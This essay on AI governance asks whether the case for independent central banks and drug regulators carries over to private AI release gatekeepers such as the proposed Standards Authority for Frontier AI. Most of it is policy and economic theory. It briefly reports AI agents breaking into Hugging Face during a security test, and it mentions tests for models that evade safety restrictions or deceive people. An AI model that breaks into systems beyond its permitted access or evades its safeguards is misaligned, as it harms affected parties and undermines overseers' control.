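# Central Banks, Drug Regulators and Private Gatekeepers for AI Releases: Does the Case for Unelected Experts Carry Over?

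## What an unelected expert body is and what its defenders must show

Most democracies leave some public decisions to expert bodies that voters neither elect nor vote out. Central banks set interest rates, drug regulators decide which medicines may go on sale, and competition authorities block mergers. Political scientists call these bodies non-majoritarian institutions because their authority does not rest on winning a majority of votes. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* (Bovens and Schillemans, 2020) cites a count of almost 500 independent regulators in almost 100 countries, across seven sectors that include pharmaceuticals and financial markets. Governments set up 85 per cent of them in the 1990s and 2000s.

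In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and is modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices US brokers, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies intend to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

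A release gatekeeper is a body whose refusal stops or delays the release of a model. It is a consortium if the developers it judges also founded, fund or control it. Defenders of such a body can ask why unelected experts are acceptable at central banks and drug regulators but not here. The answer depends on what made those public bodies acceptable.

### The definition, and the public act behind it

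Giandomenico Majone, the best-known defender of delegated regulation, introduced the term "non-majoritarian" for regulatory agencies. The usual definition comes from Thatcher and Stone Sweet's *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (2002). They define a non-majoritarian institution as a "governmental" entity that holds and uses a grant of specialised public authority, separate from that of other institutions, and is neither directly elected by the people nor directly managed by elected officials. They exclude the ordinary offices of a ministry, which a minister controls, but include an agency with formal ties to a ministry if it is not simply one of the ministry's departments.

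They define delegation separately, as "an authoritative decision, formalised as a matter of public law" that moves policy-making power from elected politicians, or from the organs they manage, to a non-majoritarian institution "whether public or private". This doesn't quite fit their definition of such an institution, which describes it as governmental. The sensible reading is that a private organisation can qualify once a public act has given it public authority.

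The public act can be hasty. Thatcher and Stone Sweet note that Britain's Labour government made the Bank of England independent almost overnight in 1997, without having promised it in the election manifesto. Voters had no say on that question, but an elected government made the decision, and a later one could ask Parliament to undo it.

A body to which nobody has delegated authority is therefore not a non-majoritarian institution, however expert its staff or important its decisions. Thatcher and Stone Sweet note that private acts of delegation also create systems of governance, such as the modern corporation, but they leave those aside to study public authority. They do not condemn bodies that fall outside their definition.

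But much of the theory depends on the public act. It treats elected politicians as "principals" and the body as their "agent". The principals set the agent's terms in advance and keep some means of correcting it later. Thatcher and Stone Sweet call the agent's freedom its "zone of discretion", which is the sum of the powers the principals delegated minus the sum of the controls they kept. A body that companies set up by themselves has no delegated powers and faces none of the controls that go with delegation. It may still have a great deal of power from contracts and its members' market share, but this formula does not measure that kind of power.

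So the founders of a private gatekeeper must argue by analogy, because they cannot simply claim that it belongs to an accepted class. They have to show that it shares whatever makes the members of that class acceptable.

### How a central bank and a drug regulator are built

Congress created the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, by statute in 1913. The President nominates and the Senate confirms its seven governors, who serve single terms of 14 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2026). The governors sit with five presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks on the committee that sets interest rates. Fees and income from the securities it owns fund the Fed, so Congress does not approve its budget. Private banks that join the system buy stock in it and choose two-thirds of the directors of the regional banks, but the law caps the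 dividend on that stock, and the governors hold seven of the twelve votes on interest rates. The President may remove a governor only "for cause". In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld that protection by five votes to four and held that a governor must first have notice and a hearing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains. Nobody outside the Fed can reverse a decision on rates unless Congress changes the law, and Congress could also rewrite the Fed's goals or abolish it.

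Elected politicians control a drug regulator much more closely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets its powers from Congress, which has forbidden companies to sell a new drug until the agency approves it. The President nominates its commissioner, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss the commissioner at any time. Its money comes partly from the annual budget that Congress votes and partly from fees that drug companies pay under a 1992 statute. The agency is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary can overrule it. Kathleen Sebelius did so as secretary in 2011, when she stopped the agency from letting girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. Courts can set its decisions aside, and Congress could abolish it by an ordinary law. Thatcher and Stone Sweet found much the same pattern among European regulators, which have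 narrow powers, depend on yearly budgets and can have their decisions undone by a statute, a court or sometimes a minister's order.

Thatcher and Stone Sweet attribute the difference partly to why politicians delegate. Politicians who delegate to obtain expertise can keep many means of correction, but those who delegate to make a promise believable cannot, because they could also use those means to break the promise.

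American law has recently widened the gap. On the day it protected the Fed's governors, the Supreme Court also ruled 6–3 that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The same now probably holds for dozens of similar commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Its companion analysis treats the Fed as the only exception for now. Anyone who cites the independence of American regulators in general can therefore point to much less of it than before June 2026.

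### The democratic objection and the answers to it

The objection is that people must live under decisions made by officials they cannot remove. Bovens and Schillemans illustrate it with the European Central Bank. In July 2012 its head, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and financial markets calmed immediately. From 2015 the bank bought 60 to 80 billion euros of bonds and other assets a month. Critics complained that the purchases gave southern governments less reason to balance their budgets and endangered northern pension systems, but Dutch pensioners who agreed could not vote the bank's leaders out of office.

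One reply is that these bodies are less independent than they look. An agency that decides its cases alone may still depend on the government for its money and legal framework. Bovens and Schillemans cite a survey in seven Western countries in which almost all heads of autonomous agencies named central government as their most important stakeholder. This weakens the objection to public agencies, but the reply doesn't apply to a private body that has neither public money nor a statute.

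Some theorists argue that democracy requires both majority control and watchdogs, such as ombudsmen and courts of audit, that prevent abuses of power and protect minorities. This is a good defence of bodies that watch the government. It applies less directly to a body that would watch companies, and even less if the companies own it.

The more common reply separates three kinds of legitimacy, or grounds for accepting a decision as binding. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy in 1970, and Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" for what happens in between. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) gives input, throughput and output legitimacy the plainer names political, procedural and performance legitimacy.

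Input legitimacy comes from citizens having a say in decisions. A tax passed by parliament has it because voters can replace the parliament. Unelected bodies have it only indirectly, as when an elected President and Senate choose the Federal Reserve's governors. Throughput legitimacy comes from fair, open and competent procedure. The Fed, for example, publishes minutes of its rate-setting meetings and independently audited accounts, and its chair testifies before Congress. Output legitimacy comes from good results, and the standard example is a central bank that keeps inflation low.

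These grounds can only partly substitute for one another. Schmidt argues that good results can make up for the public having little say, and that a strong say can make up for mediocre results. Careful procedure does little to persuade the public to forgive bad results or the lack of a say, but corrupt or biased procedure damages a body's standing even when its results are good. An unelected body therefore has to rely mostly on results, which a new one doesn't have yet, and it can still lose its standing through bias.

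Output legitimacy is the usual justification for these institutions, but Thatcher and Stone Sweet think it leaves out too much. It assumes that people agree on what a good result is. A central bank that holds inflation down may push unemployment up, and people who lose their jobs may not call that success. Somebody has to decide what the body is for before anyone can judge its performance. Congress did this for the Fed by setting the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Fed itself then interpreted "stable prices" as 2 per cent inflation, so the experts also helped define the goals, within limits set by Congress.

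### What an argument by precedent has to do

Someone who argues by precedent applies a conclusion from an accepted case to a disputed one. They have to name the features that justified the accepted case and show that the disputed case shares them. Other similarities don't support the conclusion. For example, hedge funds employ unelected economists, as central banks do, but that doesn't justify letting hedge funds set interest rates.

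According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Independence* (2026), the economic argument for independent monetary policy is that people whom the law shields from short-term politics have different incentives. It does not assume that experts are better qualified. The Fed also regulates banks, under the same leadership, but there the link between independence and good outcomes is less clear because regulation involves political trade-offs. A defender who cites the Fed as a precedent therefore has to specify which of its jobs they mean.

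Central banks and regulators also differ as precedents. Gilardi (2007), in *The Same, But Different*, compared their formal independence across Western Europe. Both kinds of body meet Thatcher and Stone Sweet's definition, and scholars explain both by the need to make promises credible. Yet central banks were more independent in countries with many "veto players" (actors whose agreement is needed to change policy), while regulators were more independent in countries with few. Where a government faced a higher risk of losing office to rivals with different preferences, regulators were more independent and central banks less so. Gilardi studied when politicians grant independence, not when they should. Even so, his findings are a reason not to assume that what is true of one kind of body is true of the other because they share a label.

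Central banks are strongly insulated from politicians because they have to protect a promise to keep inflation low. Drug regulators have expertise, but politicians keep firm control over them. Neither the Fed nor the FDA is therefore a precedent for a body that combines the FDA's expertise with the Fed's insulation.

The case for the public bodies depends mostly on five features, each worth looking for in a private gatekeeper.

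- There is a promise that needs protecting. Somebody has good reason to make it now and will be tempted to break it later, and handing the decision to another body makes it believable. For a gatekeeper, one would want to know whose promise it is and whether the promiser has really given up the power to break it.
- The body has real expertise. It knows things that elected officials cannot easily learn for themselves, and that knowledge goes a long way towards settling the question it has to decide.
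- The task is not redistributive. Majone separates policies that can leave everyone better off from policies that take from some to give to others, and would keep the second sort with elected politicians.
- The body is independent of those it regulates. Bovens and Schillemans point out that regulators often face powerful firms with the money and expertise to influence policy and contest decisions. Distance from politicians is of little use if a regulator ends up serving those firms in place of the public, which is what political scientists mean by capture.
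- The body has a legal mandate, a statement in law of its purpose, powers and limits. Courts and legislators can hold it to that text, and without one it has no public authority to exercise.

Either the promise or the expertise can be a reason to delegate, so a defender does not need both. The remaining features are conditions on what the body may do and how it must relate to firms and the law. Extra expertise does not make up for missing one of these conditions and, if anything, makes a biased judgement harder for outsiders to catch. A private gatekeeper that fails one of them might still have some other claim to authority, but that claim could not rest on the analogy with central banks or drug regulators.

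## The private bodies proposed to decide on AI releases

Whether the Fed or the FDA is a useful precedent for a private body depends on what powers that body would have, and the proposals of 2026 differ widely on this. Such a body can do three jobs. It can set standards for which tests a developer should run before release and what results are good enough. It can test a particular model and report the findings. Or it can act as a gatekeeper and decide whether the model may be released.

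One organisation may do all three jobs, but they are often split between several. For a new American drug, the FDA sets the requirements, the manufacturer runs the trials, and the FDA decides. Most of the democratic worry is about the last job, deciding. A company can ignore a published standard, and it can release a model over a tester's objections if it is willing to take the criticism, but it can't release one without a gatekeeper's approval unless it breaks a law or a contract, or loses something it needs.

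### Washington's interventions in 2026

The US government held up frontier releases before any private body could. An executive order in early June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, 2026). Anthropic had to pull the models and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed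 to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly in early July after talks and testing with the Commerce Department, during which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it made "many changes" (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). The department's testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Its director resigned in July after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

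### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic's models was "a bit of a wake-up call". On 14 July he published an alternative to such improvised orders. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed that the United States establish a standards body along the lines of a "federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation". A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, in the US usually under a federal agency. Hassabis's example was FINRA, which works under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

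Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete for technical staff. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In his interview with Axios, Hassabis went further and described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour). The other members would come from industry and government.

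The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and a threshold on each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". This would apply regardless of the country of origin or whether the developer kept the model private or published it for anyone to download. Weaker models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would keep revising the thresholds as models improved, and by doing so would change its own jurisdiction. The FDA cannot change its jurisdiction this way because Congress wrote the definition of a drug.

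At first, Frontier Labs would share their models voluntarily, for review "up to 30 days before release". Because 30 days is a maximum, a lab that handed over a model two days before launch would still comply. The assessments would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on those related to national security. Some tests would check whether a model that acts on its own tries to get round its safety restrictions or deceive people. The labs would help write the early tests. Later, the body would develop the expertise to write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't tune their models to pass.

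The assessments would be voluntary at first. Once they had proved "effective and robust", Hassabis wrote, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market, which would make the body a gatekeeper. He did not specify who would judge whether the assessments were good enough, or who would make passing compulsory. A rule that bound every developer, including foreign ones that had never agreed to it, would presumably need government action, so the second stage depends on the federal side of the plan.

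The framework could also go beyond releases and, if the situation became serious enough, include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Hassabis again did not specify who would decide whether it was necessary. A release gatekeeper rules on one finished model at a time, but a slowdown would affect every lab at once and apply to models that did not yet exist. It is closer to a central bank's decision on interest rates than to a drug approval, and neither FINRA nor the FDA does anything much like it.

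His rivals Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised the proposal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and Jack Clark, co-founder of rival Anthropic, called it "excellent".

### Amodei's agency and Altman's forum

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something stricter a month earlier in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that he published it on 10 June, two days before the government acted against his own company's models. Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the public agency that must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

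Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei would confine this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

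Amodei wrote that under this scheme a government agency might do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private organisations to do it. In the second case, the government would remain the gatekeeper. A bad report from a private tester would matter a great deal, but it would take a public official to act on it. That official would answer to an elected government and presumably to the courts.

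In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman called for a US-led international forum of government representatives, independent experts and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

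This last function of Altman's forum would deny a non-compliant country or company access to models that others can already use, whereas Hassabis and Amodei would keep an unsafe model off the market. Altman had raised the idea at a G7 summit in France in June. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that he hoped common standards would help to secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", as Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports.

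It is hard to say how much power the forum would have, because the bodies cited as precedents have different powers. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements that states have signed. At the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair and which can only recommend rules to national regulators. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors would find it harder to check a model trained inside a data centre than an aircraft or an enrichment plant.

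For the United States, OpenAI proposed relying on the existing public office. Its June blueprint called for a stronger CAISI and a federal law that would build on the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and override state rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

All three chief executives therefore wanted governments involved. Axios found that they differed mainly over whether the government should be the only final referee. In these documents, none of them proposed that the companies set up a body on their own.

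### How the plan lost its government side

Hassabis briefed the Trump administration before he published, and he told Axios that the response was "very positive". He wanted the body working before the end of the year. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create one, according to 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

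The draft then stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Stan reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Congress offered no alternative because it was making little progress before the November midterm elections.

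李 reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. SAFA's founders can therefore say, with some justification, that they are doing what the government asked. But an informal request has no basis in public law, so it is not delegation as Thatcher and Stone Sweet define it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a safety standards body before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Safety incidents had made the matter more urgent, especially one in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. Anthropic was therefore helping to plan a body with none of the public power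 that its chief executive had asked for in June.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA would concentrate on testing and auditing and leave general ethical principles alone, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The reports give it four tasks:

- It would support tests by third parties before a developer releases a model.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
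- It would turn the safety promises that the labs have already made voluntarily into specific practices.
- It would set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and labs.

The last task may give SAFA the most power. If the founding companies agreed to accept audits only from people SAFA had approved, SAFA could influence the result of every audit without examining a model.

The founders had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which already does some testing. 李 reports that part of the working group doubts CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models, and that some members want to add further tests to CAISI's. 李 describes SAFA as a stronger successor in spirit to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group the same three companies founded with Microsoft. 李 also says SAFA could take a direct part in testing,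 though this appears to be an ambition rather than a decision.

Membership was also open. The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. As in Hassabis's plan, SAFA would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment. Some in the industry fear that this would shut competitors out of writing the rules, and the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel", The Straits Times reported.

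Judging by the names under discussion, the founders want public credibility. For the senior posts, the working group has considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to 金融界, the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, but 李 adds that they had not yet contacted some of the people on the list.

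SAFA's enforcement powers remain unknown, since the founders had not set them out when Stan reported on the plan on 28 September. The companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, which was still possible in early December. On the published evidence, SAFA would set standards and might also test. Nobody has reported that it would have a veto, so anyone who objects to SAFA deciding which models people may use is, for now, objecting to a power the founders have not announced.

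The table shows who would do each job under each plan.

| Plan | Sets standards | Tests models | Can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with the labs' help at first | The body, with federal agencies and National Labs | Nobody at first, later the body for the US market |
| Amodei's federal regulator | The government, on the FAA model | A public agency or authorised private evaluators | The government |
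| Altman's international forum | The forum | Unclear, though the forum would analyse capabilities and risks | No veto described, but the forum could limit who gets access |
| SAFA, as reported | SAFA | Third parties, and possibly SAFA | No veto reported |

### How a body without legal power could hold up a release

A private body can become a gatekeeper without a statute if enough companies treat its verdict as binding. The September reports do not attribute such a plan to SAFA's founders, but the founders would have several ways to carry one out.

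The simplest arrangement is a contract in which each member promises not to release a frontier model until an approved auditor has passed it, and agrees to pay a penalty for breaking that promise. Hollywood ran a similar system for decades. Although no law required it, from 1934 the big American studios agreed not to release any film without a seal of approval from their own trade association, and faced a $25,000 fine if they did. The system worked largely because the studios also owned many of the best cinemas, so a film without a seal had few good places to play.

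The same history shows how such a system fails. In 1948 the Supreme Court found that the studios had broken antitrust law, and they had to start selling their cinemas. When the association refused a seal to *The Man with the Golden Arm* in 1955, its distributor, United Artists, left and released the film anyway. A member of a contract among AI developers could likewise leave if it wanted to release a model badly enough. Antitrust law might also limit what competitors can agree to.

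Expulsion is the usual penalty in a membership body, and its force depends on what members lose. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts a broker out of business. A developer expelled from SAFA would lose only the "frontier" label, which Hassabis expects to carry prestige. That loss could still hurt if customers had learned to look for the label, but a developer with a much better model than its rivals might reasonably bet that customers would come anyway.

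The penalty would be much more severe if other businesses helped enforce it. Many companies use AI models through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and most developers rent computing power from a few large providers. If those providers refused to host a frontier model because SAFA had not cleared it, a developer without its own data centres would struggle to sell it. The payment card industry already enforces a standard this way. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks wrote a common security standard for anyone who handles card data, and the banks that process payments impose it on shops by contract. A shop that fails to comply risks fines and can lose the ability to take cards, which for many shops would be as bad as losing a licence. At least one of the necessary cloud providers, Google, is already involved as a founder of SAFA.

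Insurers could apply gentler pressure by charging more to cover harm from a model that lacked approval, or by refusing to cover it. Electrical goods provide a precedent, as American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, to test equipment for them. Pressure from insurers would work better on the businesses that use AI than on the largest developers, some of which could afford to carry the risk themselves.

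Governments could also help as customers, by buying only approved models. US agencies have some reason to, since under a 1995 statute they must use privately developed technical standards where practical. However, the statute favours standards from bodies that work by consensus, and under federal guidance such bodies should be open and balanced between different interests. A club of three developers would have trouble meeting that test. Even if it did, the developer of an unapproved model could still sell it to everyone else.

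All of these means work only if the developer needs something from someone who cooperates with the gatekeeper. They would therefore work best on companies like SAFA's founders, which sell access to models kept on their own or rented machines. They would do little about a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, especially one abroad, because there is no single service to cut off once copies have spread. Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months open-source models could have dangerous cyber capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats, beyond any government's control. A purely private gatekeeper would have even less control over such models than a government does.

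## The credibility argument for central banks, applied to AI releases

Economists defend independent central banks mainly because governments have trouble keeping a promise of low inflation. A government can make this promise sincerely and still do better by breaking it later, and anyone who deals with the government can foresee this. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. AI developers also make promises they may later want to break, such as a promise to hold back a dangerous model. Having another body make that decision might help them in the same way.

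### Why a sincere promise of low inflation fails

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, it makes sense for the government to protect them, and people build anyway because they know this.

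Kydland and Prescott made the same argument about inflation, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in two papers in 1983. A simple version takes two equations. The first describes output, y:

y = yₙ + a(π − πᵉ)

Here yₙ is the normal level of output, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. Workers and firms agree wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour turns out to be cheap, firms hire more people and output exceeds its normal level. The number a measures the strength of this effect. The second equation gives the government's loss, which it wants to make as small as possible:

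L = π² + λ(y − yₙ − k)²

The government dislikes inflation, but it also wants output to be k above normal, perhaps because taxes discourage people from working as much as would be best for the country. It puts weight λ on output.

A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of λk², since people would expect zero and output would be normal. A government that can't bind itself chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations. It raises π until a little more inflation costs as much as the extra output is worth, which happens where

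π = λa(k − a(π − πᵉ))

People understand these incentives, so they expect the inflation they get. Setting πᵉ equal to π gives π = λak. Since nobody is surprised, output stays at its normal level and the inflation brings no benefit.

With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 2, the loss at zero inflation is 0.5 × 2² = 2. If people believe the promise of zero, the government can do better by breaking it, because inflation of two-thirds raises output by two-thirds and cuts the loss to about 1.33. But people who anticipate this will expect two-thirds, and the government's best choice is then 0.89. Expected and actual inflation keep rising until both reach 1, where the loss is 1 + 2 = 3. The government can't lower the loss by choosing zero on its own, because if people still expected 1, output would fall below normal and the loss would be 4.5.

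The government would therefore be better off without the power to choose. It could hand that power to somebody else, but Barro and Gordon also considered whether concern for its reputation could make it keep its promise. Suppose people who have been fooled once expect inflation of 1 in the following period. The government gains 0.67 now by breaking its promise and loses 1 in the next period, so it will keep its word if it values the next period at more than two-thirds of the present one. Delegation matters most for a government that values the next period less than that, such as one facing an election.

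### What a conservative central banker costs

Giving the decision to somebody with the same preferences isn't enough, because they would face the same temptation. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's λ is 0.1 rather than 0.5, average inflation in the example falls from 1 to 0.2.

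The drawback of a conservative banker is that output falls further when something goes wrong. Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 3 if inflation did not change. A banker who shared the public's preferences would let inflation rise by 1 and limit the fall in output to 2. The conservative banker would let inflation rise by only 0.27, and output would fall by 2.7. Rogoff concluded that the best banker cares more about inflation than the public does but still gives some weight to output.

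A gatekeeper for AI models would face a similar tradeoff. If its decision-makers feared harm more than the public did, they would resist pressure to release a dangerous model, but they would also hold back some models worth having, such as one that could help defenders during a wave of cyberattacks. Rogoff's remedy also depends on who makes the appointment and why. Some of the people considered as SAFA's scientific advisers, such as Beth Barnes of METR, have spent years on the dangers of advanced AI and might fit his description. But advisers don't make the decisions, and a board that weighed harm and profit exactly as the founding companies do would give in to pressure whenever those companies would.

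### Whether independence lowers inflation

The best-known evidence is Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers' *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They scored the legal independence of central banks in 16 rich countries and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and inflation of about 3 per cent a year. New Zealand and Spain had some of the least independent banks and inflation of about 8 per cent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment. These results are roughly consistent with the model, in which lower inflation does not reduce average output, but they are correlations across only 16 countries.

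Adam Posen argued that the financial sector's opposition to inflation explains both central bank independence and low inflation. Banks and other financial firms often lose from inflation, and in some countries they have enough political power to get an independent central bank and make sure it keeps inflation down. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he built a measure of this opposition from features such as the structure of the banking system and the number of political parties. Once he controlled for it, independence no longer predicted inflation. Posen later tested the credibility mechanism more directly. If independence makes a central bank's promises believable, people should lower their inflation expectations as soon as the bank announces a fight against inflation, and the country should lose less output as inflation falls. He found that countries with independent central banks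 lost at least as much output as others.

Later studies haven't settled the matter. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, especially in more democratic countries. In 2021, Philipp Baumann, Michael Schomaker and Enzo Rossi used methods designed to separate cause from correlation and found no strong support for the claim that long-standing independence necessarily lowers inflation.

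Independence and low inflation generally seem to go together, but the law granting independence may not do much on its own. If Posen is right, a promise holds when some powerful group wants it kept. A central bank's promise is also easier to check than an AI gatekeeper's would be, because governments publish inflation figures every month. The worst harms from AI are supposed to be rare, so a careless gatekeeper could have a clean record for years.

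### From central banks to regulators

In *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (2000), Majone extended the argument from monetary policy to regulation. Elected politicians, he wrote, hold power only until the next election, and a new majority can legitimately undo what the old one did, so they have short horizons and no good way to commit to a long-term policy. He applied Rogoff's logic to the heads of regulatory agencies, who are often personally committed to goals such as competition or a clean environment, and so are likely to care more about the agency's legal objectives than the government or the typical voter does.

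Privatised utilities are a clear example. As Gilardi explains, a government that wants private money for electricity or telephones promises investors fair rules. Once investors have built the plants and laid the cables, they can't easily leave, and the government may be tempted to favour the old state monopoly. Investors who foresee this stay away. An independent regulator makes the promise more believable.

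Politicians can also be tempted to overrule experts in individual cases. Majone describes how the European Commission, which decides mergers by a vote of all its members, allowed three European tube manufacturers to merge in January 1994, although the competition commissioner and his merger staff had recommended blocking the deal. A government that wanted its national AI champion to beat foreign rivals might similarly overrule a safety regulator.

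In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), Majone separated delegation for efficiency from delegation for credibility. A politician who wants to save time or obtain expertise needs an agent who shares the politician's aims and follows orders, but making a promise believable requires a trustee, who looks after something on behalf of others and doesn't take orders from whoever appointed them. Majone argued in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* that this fiduciary principle should be central to how such institutions work.

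If SAFA's founders control its budget, appointments and standards, it can still save them money by running tests once instead of three times, but it remains their agent. To make their promises believable, they would have to give up that control.

The evidence fits Majone's theory only in part. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of EU legislation that gave powers to the Commission and found, to his surprise, that legal constraints were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility than for efficiency. This needn't contradict Majone, because a rule written in advance differs from an order given later, but it suggests that politicians don't leave their trustees unconstrained.

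Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, tested whether the need for credibility explains which regulators become independent. He studied 33 regulators of electricity, telecommunications, financial markets, food safety and pharmaceuticals in seven Western European countries. He coded 21 legal features of each, such as the length of its head's term, the grounds for dismissal and the source of its budget, and combined them into an independence score from 0 to 1. The Italian and Belgian electricity regulators scored 0.75, the German drug regulator scored 0.21, and sectors that a ministry still ran scored 0.

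Regulators of markets were much more independent than regulators of food and drugs. This difference, the number of veto players and the interaction between the two accounted for just under half of the variation in scores. Majone had expected the need for credibility to matter for both economic and social regulation, but Gilardi's results supported this only for economic regulation. The British and Swedish drug regulators were exceptions, scoring about 0.7. The scores measure independence on paper, and the test can't show whether anyone believed the promises.

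A body that checks AI models for danger is more like a food or drug regulator than one that reassures investors in power stations. European governments mostly didn't give food and drug regulators the strongest protection from political control, so their example gives little support for a highly insulated AI gatekeeper.

### Who stops the delegator from taking the power back

Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only moves the commitment problem. If a government can't commit itself to low inflation, there is no obvious reason to believe its commitment to leave the central bank alone, because a government that wants inflation can dismiss the banker or change the law.

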